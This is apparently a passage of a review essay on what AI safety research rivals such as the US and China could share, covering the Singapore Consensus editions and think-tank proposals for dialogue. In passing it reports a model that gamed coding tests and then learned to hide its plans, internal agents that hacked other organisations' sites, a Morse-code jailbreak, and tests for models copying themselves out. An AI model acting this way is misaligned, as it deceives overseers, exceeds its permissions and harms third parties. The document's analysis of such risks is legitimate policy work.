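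The paper also seems to judge the areas by different standards. It rates verification as a minimal risk for advancing the frontier because partners can avoid the research that might do so. It applies the same reasoning to protocols, saying that partners can avoid topics that involve national security secrets. Yet it rates evaluations as a moderate risk for exposing sensitive information because of tests for weapons and hacking, even though it points out that rivals could leave those out and work together on tests for false or biased content. The differences between the ratings would probably shrink if the paper judged every area by its safest projects, or every area by its most dangerous ones.

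For this reason, the four risks are more useful than the ratings. A government can apply them to a particular project, as in the example above, without deciding whether evaluations in general are safe to share. The amount of detail shared also matters. Participants in a workshop on modelling AI risks, described in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), favoured sharing general insights widely while keeping detailed scenarios and numbers for trusted technical bodies. Under that approach, an American institute might tell China that a type of model can help with a biological attack, without explaining how it found out.

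The result should also depend on how much the partners trust each other. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) summarises a study by Jeffrey Ding of how the United States shared, or failed to share, nuclear safety technology with Moscow and Beijing. Ding found that sharing complex technologies requires closer technical cooperation and more trust, because each side risks exposing sensitive information. Bucknall and colleagues cite Ding's study, but their table has one set of ratings for all rivals, even though the United States might accept a verification project with a rival it partly trusts and reject the same project with one it trusts less.

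The largest gap in the ratings is that they leave out the benefits of cooperation, although the paper discusses why rivals have worked together in the past. Some wanted to deal with dangers that neither could manage alone, make an accidental conflict less likely, or share costs, as with the International Space Station. Gains like these could change a government's choice between two projects. For example, a somewhat risky verification method that made an important agreement possible could be more worthwhile than a protocol that is safe to write but that nobody follows.

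Other researchers have tried to identify the benefits. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) argues that verification technology favours collaboration because every country gains when all of them adopt the same standard. It cites the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, in which the United States and the Soviet Union tested ways of monitoring each other's underground nuclear explosions while still competing in weapons. This supports the favourable verdict on verification, though the experiment served a treaty the two governments had already signed in 1974.

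*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) estimates the benefit by modelling two countries that pause their research on AI capabilities and commit to doing the same amount of safety research, so that the country behind comes to know as much about safety as the leader. With matched safety research, a three-year pause that both countries honour cuts the probability of a global catastrophe from 2.3% to 1.6%. Both countries also have good reason to keep cooperating until month 25.5 instead of month 18.9. These figures depend on the model's assumptions, including that safety research does not speed up progress in capabilities. The model therefore leaves out the two risks at the top of Bucknall and colleagues' list.

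Later publications have used the paper's conclusions more than its method. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* cites it when naming areas for mutually beneficial cooperation, including some risk evaluations, although Bucknall and colleagues consider evaluations one of the harder areas to cooperate on. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) cite it as evidence that rivals can cooperate, as rivals did in the Cold War. They also cite its warning that verification can expose sensitive information, and conclude that researchers need to find verification methods that reveal as little as possible.

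The authors did not rate alignment or interpretability. They chose areas where cooperation was already emerging or had prominent supporters, and they don't claim to cover everything. But the IDAIS scientists had named alignment as a priority in 2023, and the paper's example of a capability spillover, training models on people's ratings, is an alignment method. The authors come closest to a verdict when they discuss techniques that reliably stop an AI system from copying or improving itself without human approval. They suggest that a state could share such a technique if it lowered the risk to the world and revealed no commercial or national security secrets.

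## The Singapore Consensus and its areas of mutual interest

*The Singapore Consensus* covers nearly the whole field of AI safety research, including the alignment and interpretability work that Bucknall and colleagues did not rate, but its contributors seldom discuss whether competitors could share work on a given topic. They marked four areas as of mutual interest in the 2025 edition and more in the 2026 edition, where they also claimed more broadly that the parties can share much of what researchers learn about AI safety with little or no disadvantage to themselves.

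### How researchers wrote the two editions

A committee of eight, including Tegmark, Bengio, Russell and Ya-Qin Zhang, drafted the first edition and sent it to everyone attending the conference. It took its topics from the first *International AI Safety Report* and from research agendas that OpenAI, Anthropic, Britain's AI safety institute and others had published. The participants discussed the draft in Singapore on 26 April 2025. The committee revised it over several rounds of comments, looking for points that most of the researchers agreed on.

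The second conference took place on 18 and 19 May 2026, and the new edition came out in July. By then the committee had 14 members. The newcomers included Andrew Yao, Zhou Bowen of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, and Chris Meserole of the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies. Oskar Galeev of Concordia AI became one of three lead writers, whereas none of the five people who coordinated the writing in 2025 had worked for a Chinese organisation.

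This process works well for removing whatever people object to but less well for ranking what remains. The 2026 contributors admit that they do not all agree on which topics should come first.

Both editions cover technical research on general-purpose AI, meaning systems that can do a wide range of tasks, such as chatbots and the agents that companies build from the same models. They leave out research on AI policy. What rivals can share without undue risk is partly a policy question, which may be why both editions usually cover it in a sentence or two.

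### Important research and shareable research

Most topics are in the *Consensus* because the contributors think somebody should work on them, which does not settle whether rivals should work on them together. For example, Tegmark and colleagues describe an AI system that looked for weaknesses in how its programming work was scored, wrote "let's hack", and passed the tests without solving the problems. When its developer trained it to avoid such plans, it learned to hide them. Preventing this is important, but a company that found a solution would also have a better programming system to sell, and the *Consensus* does not discuss whether it should share the solution with competitors.

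Sharing research on some topics would defeat its purpose. The Singapore Consensus (2025) calls for ways to stop unwanted *distillation*, in which someone trains a new model to imitate a stronger one. Rival companies are among the most likely to try this, so a developer would be especially reluctant to explain its defences to them.

In its 2025 edition, the Singapore Consensus marks areas of mutual interest at the start of the part on risk assessment and in two of the thirteen numbered sections. It marks none in the longest part, on building trustworthy systems, which contains most of the work on alignment and interpretability. In the introduction, however, the Consensus states that all three parts of the agenda contain topics on which competitors might cooperate, including "certain verification mechanisms, risk-management standards, and risk evaluations". It cites the Oxford-led paper for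 this but does not specify which mechanisms, standards or evaluations.

### The four areas marked in 2025

**Risk thresholds.** If a model can substantially help people carry out cyberattacks, its developer might treat that as an unacceptable risk. The Singapore Consensus suggests that companies and governments may gain from sharing or jointly developing carefully defined thresholds, even with competitors. It doesn't explain why, but a plausible reason is that a developer that stops at a threshold alone may lose customers to one that carries on. Sharing a threshold also reveals very little about how to build a model.

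A company can easily publish a threshold but may find it hard to keep to. The company with the strongest model reaches any shared threshold first, and it must then add safeguards or wait while others catch up. The 2026 contributors note that some companies have revised their safety frameworks when their models crossed the old thresholds or when new regulations took effect.

The Singapore Consensus describes some assessment of dangerous capabilities as a mutual interest. A company or country that discovers a new system could help criminals around the world may want to warn others so that they can reduce the danger. However, the paper warns that techniques that go beyond testing and bring out *more* dangerous abilities in a system "could be sensitive to share".

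Following this advice would mean sharing the finding but not the method, and the two are hard to separate in practice. Tegmark and colleagues mention a system that consistently gave instructions for building bombs when people asked in Morse code, a flaw discovered only after its release. A developer could hardly warn competitors about this in useful detail without telling them the trick. That may not matter much with Morse code, but it would matter a good deal if the trick were a training method that draws out a model's knowledge of pathogens.

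Testing also depends on elicitation. The contributors ask for two kinds of new research on dangerous capabilities, and one of them is more reliable elicitation, though they suspect that rivals cannot safely share this kind of work.

**Logged incidents and the systems for recording them.** Competing aircraft makers voluntarily share accident data. The contributors think AI developers and countries could similarly learn from each other's serious failures, which would also help keep the public's trust. Aircraft accidents are hard to hide, however. The 2026 contributors point out that AI developers first use their most capable models internally, without outside oversight, so a company that reports a failure there gives its competitors and critics information they would not otherwise have.

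**Assessment of risk-management frameworks.** A safety framework is of little use if one person's mistake can defeat it. The Singapore Consensus calls for developers to share what has worked and what has failed, but acknowledges that researchers can't assess the frameworks well until companies reveal more about how they manage risks. This area is close to the Oxford paper's category of protocols and best practices, which received the lowest rating for every risk.

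### What changed in 2026

| Area | 2025 edition | 2026 edition | Reason the contributors give |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk thresholds | Marked | Marked | Companies and governments may gain by sharing them or setting them together |
| Assessment of dangerous capabilities | Marked in part, with a warning about elicitation | Described as a shared global interest, without the warning | Others can act on news of a danger (2025); better tests may be critical within months (2026) |
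| Incident reporting | Marked | Marked | Everyone can learn from serious failures |
| Assessment of risk-management frameworks | Marked | Not marked separately | Developers can learn from each other's practices and mistakes |
| Filters for training data | Discussed, not marked | Marked | Filters are easy to share, and no developer benefits from the harmful content |
| Managing the risks of open-weight models | Discussed, not marked | Marked | The models cross borders and no single developer can control them |
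| Hardware-enabled mechanisms | Discussed, not marked | Marked | They could confirm that parties keep agreements without exposing company secrets |
| Standards for AI agents | Discussed, not marked | Marked | They work only if the whole industry adopts them |

The contributors also call risk assessment as a whole a mutual interest "in many cases", and the introduction repeats the broad list of verification mechanisms, standards and evaluations. All four newly marked areas were ordinary research topics in 2025, so the lack of a mark in the first edition was poor evidence that a topic was unsuitable for sharing.

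The missing elicitation warning is harder to explain. The 2026 contributors still ask for methods that draw out harmful capabilities more reliably, and they don't say why they dropped the warning. They also report that several developers can no longer rule out a "high" risk that their models could help someone misuse biology, so a technique for drawing out such abilities is probably more sensitive now than in 2025.

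#### A new definition

In 2025, the Singapore Consensus defined an area of mutual interest as research or information that developers would "find it in their self-interest to share widely". In 2026, it defined one as something that developers have "minimal downside risks in collaborating on". The 2026 definition no longer requires that a developer gain overall, only that it risk little.

Some projects fit one definition but not the other. Suppose a company finds that its model, and probably everyone else's, can help criminals break into hospital computers. A warning would embarrass the company and might bring lawsuits, but the company could still benefit overall from giving it, because a wave of attacks would hurt the whole industry. That fits the 2025 definition better than the 2026 one. A shared glossary of safety terms fits the 2026 definition better, because it carries almost no risk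 but might bring a developer almost no benefit.

The new definition fits its main source better. Bucknall and colleagues studied the risks of cooperation and set the benefits aside, so their paper could not show that sharing was in a developer's interest. But "collaborating" is more demanding than "sharing", because a developer can share a threshold by publishing it, while joint work may let a competitor see the developer's methods and staff.

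In a note for policymakers, the second edition of the Singapore Consensus says that agreeing on research priorities and sharing much of what researchers learn is often a mutual interest that "serves every party at little to no competitive cost". This claim is broader than the one in the 2025 edition, which said only that "certain safety advances" give a minimal competitive edge.

#### The exception for intellectual property

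The Singapore Consensus says in its executive summary that research on managing AI's risks is often a mutual interest, "at least outside areas of sensitive intellectual property". This exception makes the claim easier to defend, since nobody is asking a company to hand over its training methods, but harder to test, because each company decides for itself what is sensitive. A company that wanted to share nothing could accept the principle and declare all its safety research sensitive.

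The exception also protects the wrong thing in some cases, because intellectual property is a commercial idea. A government laboratory's questions about pathogens may have no commercial value and still be dangerous if a rival obtained them. The omitted warning about elicitation covered such dangers, but the new exception mostly does not.

#### Resilience and open models

Societal resilience means preparing society for AI failures and misuse that aren't prevented. The Singapore Consensus gave it one short section in 2025. In 2026 the contributors made it a fourth part of the agenda, alongside risk assessment, development and control, because growing numbers of incidents had shown that prevention was not enough. This part includes incident response, screening of orders for synthetic DNA, and ways to identify AI agents online.

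Screening DNA orders makes a country harder to attack without improving its rival's models, which strengthens the case for sharing resilience research. But this research can also be sensitive. The contributors want tools that help defenders repair software faster, and a list of unrepaired flaws would be very useful to an attacker. In this part, they mark only incident reporting and agent standards as areas of mutual interest. Their introduction still places the topics for cooperation in the first three parts, presumably because they did not update a sentence from 2025.

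The Singapore Consensus also describes the misuse of open-weight models as a matter of shared international interest. It estimates that these models are 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones, and once the weights are public, people in any country can remove the safeguards. The argument for cooperation here rests on common danger rather than low cost. If developers of open models must test them more strictly, a company that releases its weights may face delays and extra expense, while a company that sells access to a closed model loses nothing.

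Shared filters for training data fit the low-cost claim better. The contributors cite an experiment by O'Brien and colleagues, who removed text about biological hazards from a model's training data. The model became more than ten times as resistant to relearning the material as models protected by methods applied after training. Filtering experiments are expensive and slow, so developers would save money by pooling them, and a filter doesn't make a rival's model more capable. However, a detailed filter might show its users which biological texts experts consider most dangerous.

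The remaining new areas depend more on circumstances. Hardware-enabled mechanisms could let countries check promises without exposing secrets, but only "if successfully implemented". Standards for identifying AI agents have more practical appeal, because a website cannot recognise an agent whose developer ignores the standard. Alibaba and the American companies Cisco and Okta have already written a framework for authorising agents' actions.

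### AI safety as a public good

For the new definition, the 2026 contributors cite both the Oxford-led paper and *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025). The second paper analyses the phrase "global public good", which the IDAIS scientists used in the title of their Venice statement. Its 16 authors include researchers from Tsinghua, Shanghai Jiao Tong University, Concordia AI, Oxford and the Carnegie Endowment. Their analysis supports the 2026 claim less than a reader might expect from the citation.

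Economists contrast a public good with a *club good*, such as a satellite network. One person's use of the network doesn't reduce what is available to others, but the owner can deny people access.

Blomquist and colleagues distinguish safety from the tools that produce it. A world without AI catastrophes is a public good, like a stable climate. But a company can keep a safety technique secret, and only one team at a time can use a given computer or employ a given expert. They note that countries might want to keep safety tools private to preserve a technological lead, even though sharing them would make AI safer for everyone. Much of what rivals could give each other is therefore closer to a club good, which can be shared without being used up but can also be withheld.

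How much a country gains by sharing depends partly on how the good comes about, and the authors apply three standard cases to AI:

- *Aggregate effort*: everyone has to contribute. Common standards for assessing safety are an example, because developers could move to countries that stayed out.
- *Weakest link*: the most careless participant sets the level of protection. Basic monitoring of AI works like disease control, in which an outbreak in one country can reach all the others.
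- *Single best shot*: one success is enough. If one laboratory made a breakthrough in formal verification, everyone could use it.

The leading country has the strongest reason to share in a weakest-link problem, because helping the country that is behind also protects the leader, even if it narrows its lead. Sharing is harder to secure in a best-shot problem, because the laboratory that succeeds has something valuable to bargain with, and its government may prefer to bargain with it rather than share it.

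The Singapore Consensus also describes a drawback unrelated to secrets. If everyone expects companies to give away their safety advances, companies may do less safety research. Governments similarly worry that a rival might benefit from their safety research and spend its own money on offensive AI. But some states may be rich enough, and gain enough from safety, to pay for the research whatever others do.

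#### Safety research that improves AI

Blomquist and colleagues challenge the low-cost claim most directly with their "safety-capability paradox", in which some safety measures require advanced AI and others make AI more capable. They sort safety work into two groups.

| Clearly separable from capabilities | Closely tied to capabilities |
|---|---|
| Tools that detect harmful content or discrimination | Alignment research that requires an advanced understanding of AI |
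| Testing protocols and evaluation frameworks | Evaluation frameworks that require sophisticated AI reasoning |
| Incident response plans and documentation standards | Reliability improvements that make systems perform better |
| Tools for auditing and explaining AI behaviour | Scalable oversight, which helps weaker systems or people supervise stronger ones |
| Shutdown mechanisms and access controls | |

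Evaluation frameworks appear on both sides, and interpretability is just as hard to place. The paper uses interpretability as its main example of research that could also enable riskier applications, but later lists interpretability tools among the work that researchers can credibly separate from capabilities. An official can evidently learn little from the name of a research field about whether a project in it is safe to share.

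Still, the table supports many of the choices in the *Consensus*. Incident reporting and the assessment of safety frameworks clearly belong in the left column, and risk thresholds probably do too. The broader statement that research on managing AI's risks is "often" a mutual interest also covers the right column, where the authors expect the major AI powers to resist sharing anything they think gives them a strategic advantage.

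The paper suggests using trusted intermediaries, or disclosing a safety principle while protecting the technical details. AI-capable countries outside the main rivalries could also act as "safety entrepreneurs", though the paper acknowledges that the most advanced countries are the ones competing. It presents these ideas as a basis for further research and does not measure the downsides of sharing.

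### Safety as a selling point

The 2026 contributors answer these objections only in general terms. They make the familiar point that an accident anywhere harms every developer, and they also argue that worries about safety and reliability are already a leading obstacle to businesses adopting AI, especially agents. A company that shares its safety research therefore helps expand the market for everyone, including itself.

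But if customers hesitate to buy AI agents because the agents are unreliable, the company with the most reliable agent will win those customers. Safety is then a competitive advantage, and sharing it gives that advantage away. The comparison with Boeing and Airbus depends on airlines mostly taking safety for granted when they choose between the two, and businesses can't yet do that with AI agents.

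The claim of little or no cost is therefore most believable for research that customers never notice, such as a filter for bioweapon protocols or a common form for reporting incidents, and least believable for methods that make agents dependable. The 2026 contributors nearly admit this when they discuss scalable oversight. They warn against *safetywashing*, or justifying research as safety work when it brings no net gain in safety, and note that companies could use better oversight to build systems too capable for people to monitor.

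Sharing research may also bring little benefit, even when competitors give up little by doing it. The 2026 contributors think existing methods could probably have prevented some recent incidents. On AI-generated sexual images of children, they consider the science comparatively mature and think companies mainly need to adopt common standards and safeguards that users cannot easily remove. Competitors could share those methods and give up almost nothing, but sharing would do little to change a company that already knows about them and has chosen not to use them.

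## US reports on cooperation with China, and the case against sharing

The *Singapore Consensus* leaves out policy, so it could say that much safety research can be shared with almost no downside, without analyzing what a rival government might do with it. American research institutes write for officials who have to decide what a US delegation may tell a Chinese one, so most of their reports propose topics to discuss and also name information to withhold.

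Their advice became more urgent in May 2026, when Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Beijing and their governments agreed to start a dialogue on AI. Over the next few months, several institutes published suggestions for the agenda. Nearly all of these reports support talks of some kind. An analyst who opposed all cooperation would have little reason to draw up a list of topics, so the reports are better evidence of what supporters consider safe than of how widely their view is shared in Washington.

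### How the authors chose their topics

One way to choose topics is to look for what the two sides already agree on. In *Promising Topics for U.S.–China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) compared the risks mentioned and the ways of governing AI favoured in 44 policy and company documents, 30 Chinese and 14 American, in their original languages. They found strong or moderate overlap on several points, such as concern about opaque algorithms and unreliable systems, support for involving many groups in decisions, and interest in using AI to improve safety. In an earlier version, *Promising Topics for US–China Dialogues on AI Safety and Governance*, they say they set aside topics that seemed too sensitive or that touched on existing tensions.

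This is a sensible way to find a first topic of conversation, because neither delegation has to abandon a published position. It is less helpful for judging whether the conversation would be useful, because no government favours unreliable AI and both can endorse reliability without conceding anything. The evidence is also dated, as the team gathered its documents in April 2024 and Trump has since rescinded Biden's executive order on AI.

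In *Topics for track IIs*, Guest and Williams (2024) of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank, started by screening topics for two dangers of sharing information. *Proliferation* means spreading knowledge of how to build AI with offensive or *dual-use* (both civilian and military) abilities. *Unintended capabilities disclosure* means revealing, against a government's wishes, how strong its country's AI is. Most discussions of rules and good practice pass both tests if participants keep to public information.

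Technical methods are harder to clear because of capability spillover. Guest and Williams picked out three areas where they expect little of it:

- *Multi-agent safety* keeps AI systems safe when they interact with one another. In the "flash crash" of 2010, fairly simple trading programs disrupted financial markets in this way.
- *Power aversion* stops a system from seeking money or influence that its task doesn't require. It might even make the system less capable.
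- *Anomaly detection* notices when a system is behaving strangely, for instance because it has met a situation unlike anything in its training.

The case for multi-agent safety is the most interesting because it shows what rivals could gain from working together. If an American system and a Chinese system cause problems only when they interact, neither country can find those problems by testing its own system alone.

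Guest and Williams also divide tests of dangerous abilities into two groups. They would share methods for testing whether a model can evade human control, for example by copying itself to an outside server. They would hold back methods for testing whether a model can help build a bioweapon, because a good method partly shows how to draw that help out of the model. A rival could use a model with bioweapon skills against the United States, but it is harder to see how a rival could use a model that escapes its own operators as a weapon. Guest and Williams admit that research on evasion might still help a rival build more capable AI agents.

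In *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*, Kimmel, a former American diplomat, asked thirteen people to rate twelve possible topics for government talks on the chance of progress and on importance. Seven were former US officials who had taken part in government talks with China, and six came from unofficial dialogues or AI safety work. Both groups thought cooperation would be valuable. But the former officials gave a better than even chance of progress to only two topics, nuclear risk and using new AI models to fix flaws in open-source software. The other group was more hopeful about almost every topic.

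The topics that scored highest on the two ratings combined were nuclear risk, AI's contribution to chemical, biological and similar threats, biosecurity controls on models, and the dangers from non-state actors. The ratings came from thirteen people, many of them one diplomat's contacts, so they can't establish which topics are feasible. Still, the people who had negotiated with Beijing had the lowest expectations. Participants in unofficial talks were more optimistic, perhaps partly because they can agree on a text without asking a government to carry it out.

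Other authors relied on their own judgement, including about what the White House would accept. In *Challenges and Opportunities for US-China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance*, Camp and Bachman (2025) of Sandia National Laboratories, which the US nuclear weapons agency owns, argued that government talks should deal mainly with military AI. They reasoned that the Trump administration would not want to burden American companies, and they wanted to avoid resistance from industry. A commentary from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2024) had given the opposite advice a year earlier. It favoured sharing civilian standards for testing AI, both to avoid resistance from the armed forces and because negotiators could speak more frankly with security matters out of the way.

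Camp and Bachman also want more engineers in unofficial talks. They count at least eight unofficial or semi-official US–China dialogues on AI since 2022, with participants mainly from foreign policy or the military. They suggest that Sandia's own Cooperative Monitoring Center help organise technical dialogues. They therefore have an interest in the proposal, though the centre did similar work with American and Russian scientists in the 1990s.

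The boldest and the most cautious advice differ mainly over technical research. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) describes it as safer to discuss rules and procedures than technical matters. *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, recommends that both countries publish their latest research on alignment and on controlling AI models. Three other publications take positions in between: *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (Singer, 2026) and *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan, 2026), both by China specialists at the Carnegie Endowment, and *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026), a Brookings Institution commentary.

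| Report | Topics to discuss | What to hold back or leave off the agenda |
|---|---|---|
| Guest and Williams | Lessons from companies and regulators; red lines; keeping dangerous AI from third countries; three technical areas; tests for evading control | Tests for offensive abilities; details of how companies protect model weights; unpublished facts about capabilities |
| RAND | Risk-management frameworks; red lines; incident reporting; how to run a safety institute | Technical safety methods |
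| Camp and Bachman | Military AI in government talks; technical problems in unofficial ones | Most commercial AI, in government talks |
| Singer | Tests for extreme risks; how to organise *red teams*, testers who try to make a model misbehave | Ways of prompting models to reveal sensitive data; specialist knowledge in fields such as biology |
| Sheehan | Tests for dangerous new abilities; emerging threats; experience of regulation | Techniques that add too much to a model's power; any trade of safety measures for chips |
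| MacCarthy and Schonander | Cyberattacks, weapons and unreliable systems; testing; alignment and control; security of open models | Export controls; Chinese access to US models; pressure on China to restrict open models |
| Center for American Progress | An emergency channel; a definition of a genuine security threat; ways to slow development; open publication of alignment and control research | Other proprietary technology |

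RAND lists red lines among the safer subjects because two governments can discuss where to draw a limit without explaining how their models work. MacCarthy and Schonander would postpone red lines until the two sides have built up some trust. The recommendations differ because RAND considers what a discussion might leak, while MacCarthy and Schonander consider what the governments would be willing to discuss.

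### Reasons for talking

#### Criminals and terrorists

Both governments have an interest in keeping dangerous AI away from criminals and terrorists, and officials give this reason for cooperating most readily. After the May summit, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the two countries would work on best practices to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. *Can the US and China cooperate on AI*, by Hass and Chan, reports that Treasury officials had signalled this theme before the summit. Singer, like the IDAIS scientists, thinks that neither government can contain the danger alone.

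The argument is persuasive, but the proposed agendas do not always include the topics it implies. MacCarthy and Schonander say that nearly all Chinese models are open, so a government worried about criminals might begin by asking which models companies should release openly. They rule out pressing China on this because Beijing would see it as an attempt to hold back its companies, and because American policy also encourages open models. They would instead discuss how to make open models more secure, which they call an unsolved technical problem.

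#### Accidents and escalation

The Center for American Progress is more concerned about AI systems that nobody controls. In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that internal models had hacked other organisations' sites. The Center wants American officials to open the talks with a technical briefing on one of these incidents, an attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. It quotes Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, who thinks the United States can influence China by honestly showing what it has observed and how it is responding.

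The Center also argues that the Chinese Communist Party has a selfish reason to listen, since an uncontrolled system that caused nationwide chaos could threaten the Party's rule. It thinks Beijing probably worries more about a reckless American company than a Chinese one. This is a guess about the Party's thinking, although Xi said in July 2026 that AI must always remain under human control.

Other authors fear that AI could draw the two countries into a war. CNAS (2026) warns that a race to build artificial general intelligence (AI with the full range of human abilities) could make military conflict more likely. *From Geneva AI security and US China dialogue* (Brookings, 2026) reports that Brookings' long-running unofficial dialogue with Tsinghua University continued through periods of high tension because both sides saw a risk of unintended escalation.

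#### Learning what the other side thinks

Sheehan expects leaders who know nothing about a rival's precautions to assume there are none, and to race faster as a result. In talks, each side can explain how it tests models and regulates companies. American officials could also learn from China's rules. RAND points out that all three of the Chinese AI regulations in force in early 2025 required some form of incident reporting, which American policymakers were still debating. Sheehan says they could also learn from China's system for registering and testing models, though he doesn't want the United States to copy the system's controls on speech.

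It is less certain whether more knowledge would slow a race. Guest and Williams cite two mathematical models of technology races whose results differ. In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, a race becomes more dangerous when competitors know more about each other's progress. In a later model by Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, this happens only when a small lead greatly improves a competitor's chance of winning. Both models assume that each developer behaves like a single, calculating player.

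If American officials believed that China was two years behind and then learned in a meeting that the gap was three months, they might well speed up. Sheehan's argument is stronger for knowledge about precautions than about capabilities, but a conversation about one can easily reveal the other.

#### Building habits

RAND's main historical example is the *permissive action link*, a lock that prevents unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon. The United States shared the technology with the Soviet Union during the Cold War, and RAND partly credits earlier contact between the two countries' experts. It found that a lack of such contact hindered sharing with China and Pakistan, although other conditions tended to favour it. If AI follows the same pattern, officials who wait for an emergency before meeting their Chinese counterparts may be too late.

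For the same reason, *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, by Godek and Elmgren, proposes a permanent forum. The forum would agree on definitions, exchange information regularly, set rules for how each side notifies the other of an incident, and review incidents afterwards. Godek and Elmgren model it on the existing talks between the US and Chinese armed forces about safety at sea. They conclude from precedent that such talks can last if they are held regularly, keep to a narrow subject and offer both sides something useful.

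Kimmel acknowledges less encouraging precedents. China suspended several military, law enforcement and climate dialogues after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan in 2022. When a Chinese balloon crossed the United States in 2023, the American defence secretary tried to reach his Chinese counterpart on a crisis hotline, but the Chinese military did not connect the call. An AI incident that embarrassed either government could similarly test whether the two sides would keep using an alert system.

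A forum also needs people who can act on what they hear. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that government agencies must be able to test models, set thresholds and authorise the next step. Otherwise, it says, the presidents' support produces "a channel rather than a process".

### The case for sharing little or nothing

Opponents have not set out their case as fully as supporters have. Kimmel describes a "vocal" group of unnamed people in Washington who distrust talks with Beijing. Critics who are named usually object to something more specific, such as a pause in AI development or what it would take to get China to negotiate. American policy is partly in line with the opponents' view. The AI Action Plan of July 2025 directs agencies to counter Chinese influence in international governance bodies, as China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving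 Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* notes.

#### A rival may gain more

RAND favours talks but makes the most detailed argument against sharing technology. Training a model on people's ratings can make it respect freedom and equality, but a Chinese company can use the same method to make it follow Party ideology. Interpretability research has inspired more efficient model designs in a few cases. These would be especially useful to Chinese companies, because US export controls limit their access to advanced chips.

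RAND also worries that China's armed forces may give AI systems more important tasks if safety research makes the systems easier to control. That would make China a stronger competitor, and it could cause a crisis if the systems were still somewhat unreliable. American officials once had a similar reason for not sharing locks for nuclear weapons with Pakistan. They feared that Pakistan would feel safe enough to keep its weapons closer to readiness, which would increase the overall risk.

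Sheehan replies that the United States should compare how much a technique improves safety with how much it improves capability. If a technique made a model 25 percent safer and 2 percent more capable, Americans would probably want even their adversaries to use it. These numbers are illustrative, and developers cannot yet measure safety precisely enough to apply such a rule. The rule also doesn't solve the problem that safety gains can themselves make military use more likely, since a cautious general would be more willing to use a much safer model.

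Another reply is that China's researchers will discover most of the same things anyway, so secrecy only delays them. RAND partly accepts this but answers that even a few months' lead could matter, particularly if progress at the leading companies becomes much faster. That answer is stronger for methods that make models more powerful than for methods that mainly prevent accidents, because withholding accident prevention would also expose Americans to several more months of accident-prone Chinese models.

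The balance of knowledge has also changed since RAND wrote in January 2025 that the United States clearly led in technical safety. By May 2026, the Shanghai AI Laboratory had developed its own tests for extreme risks. Singer reports that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, found the laboratory's results similar to Anthropic's. As Chinese researchers come to know more, Americans give away less by discussing tests with them and may learn more themselves.

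The Center for American Progress makes the boldest reply, claiming that better alignment and control methods give no country a lasting competitive advantage and that the United States might benefit from publishing some of them even if China published nothing. Chinese companies could build the methods into open models that people around the world would download. The Center limits this advice to alignment and control, and defends American companies' right to guard their other technology.

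RAND and the Center fear different things. Americans who mainly fear a Chinese system that its operators cannot control should want China to have the best alignment methods available, while those who mainly fear what the operators would do with an obedient system have reason to withhold them. Evidence about how much alignment research improves AI would narrow this disagreement but not end it, because the two sides would still disagree about which danger is greater.

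#### Talks may reveal secrets

Participants can reveal sensitive information without describing any technology. Guest and Williams imagine someone mentioning that a company has started testing its models for a particular dangerous ability. Listeners may conclude, rightly or wrongly, that the company's newest model has that ability. If the American side keeps returning to AI-designed bioweapons, the Chinese side may suspect that an unreleased American model has become good at designing them. A sudden increase in a company's precautions could raise the same suspicion. Participants may also reveal secrets deliberately to build trust.

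Even information that shows only how strong a country is can help a rival. A rival that learned of American superiority in AI-assisted cyber defence could spend more on attack, or compete in some other way. If it learned of a weakness in AI systems that run power stations, it would know where to strike. Uncertainty about what a country can do may also deter its enemies.

The usual answer is to limit what people say. Singer wants the US government to prepare with American AI developers, who know best which details would expose their intellectual property, but to keep in mind that the companies have their own interests. Sheehan suggests that officials can discuss broad approaches to testing if technical exchanges seem too risky. Guest and Williams recommend using published research, which the other side could read anyway.

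These precautions would probably prevent most accidental leaks, but they make the talks less informative. Guest and Williams admit that a discussion of dangerous abilities would be more productive if participants could mention what they had seen in unreleased models. They leave out the danger that spies will target attendees and say they would welcome research on it, so that part of the objection still needs an answer.

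#### Talks may cost concessions and cause delay

Some American policymakers complain that China demands concessions just for holding a dialogue. Guest and Williams cite two examples: Republicans on the House committee on competition with China, and Matt Pottinger, deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term. Guest and Williams acknowledge that a reader who shares this complaint might reject talks even if every topic on their list were perfectly safe.

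Kimmel reports a related argument that long negotiations delay any change to the status quo, and that China almost certainly wants delay in some areas. Both governments may prefer talks that achieve nothing, since each can add an item to a summit document and look responsible. Brookings' *A roadmap for a US-China AI dialogue*, written after Biden and Xi agreed in 2023 to hold talks, warned that the talks could become a forum for the "ritual airing of grievances".

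Singer says that in Geneva in 2024, the American delegation brought technical experts, while the Chinese one brought diplomats who wanted to discuss export controls. He would reject any deal that trades chips for cooperation on safety. Sheehan argues against such a deal on practical grounds, because safety research requires sustained effort and a government that does it grudgingly, as a favour to a rival, is unlikely to do it well. Sheehan thinks the Americans should leave if Chinese officials only want to bargain.

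MacCarthy and Schonander would prevent bargaining by having each side describe its own methods without negotiating or owing anything in return. They note that Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official who wants tighter controls on chips, also thinks the controls are compatible with cooperation on safety. McGuire wants more from the talks than they do, including agreements that would place some limits on China's AI and modest ones on America's.

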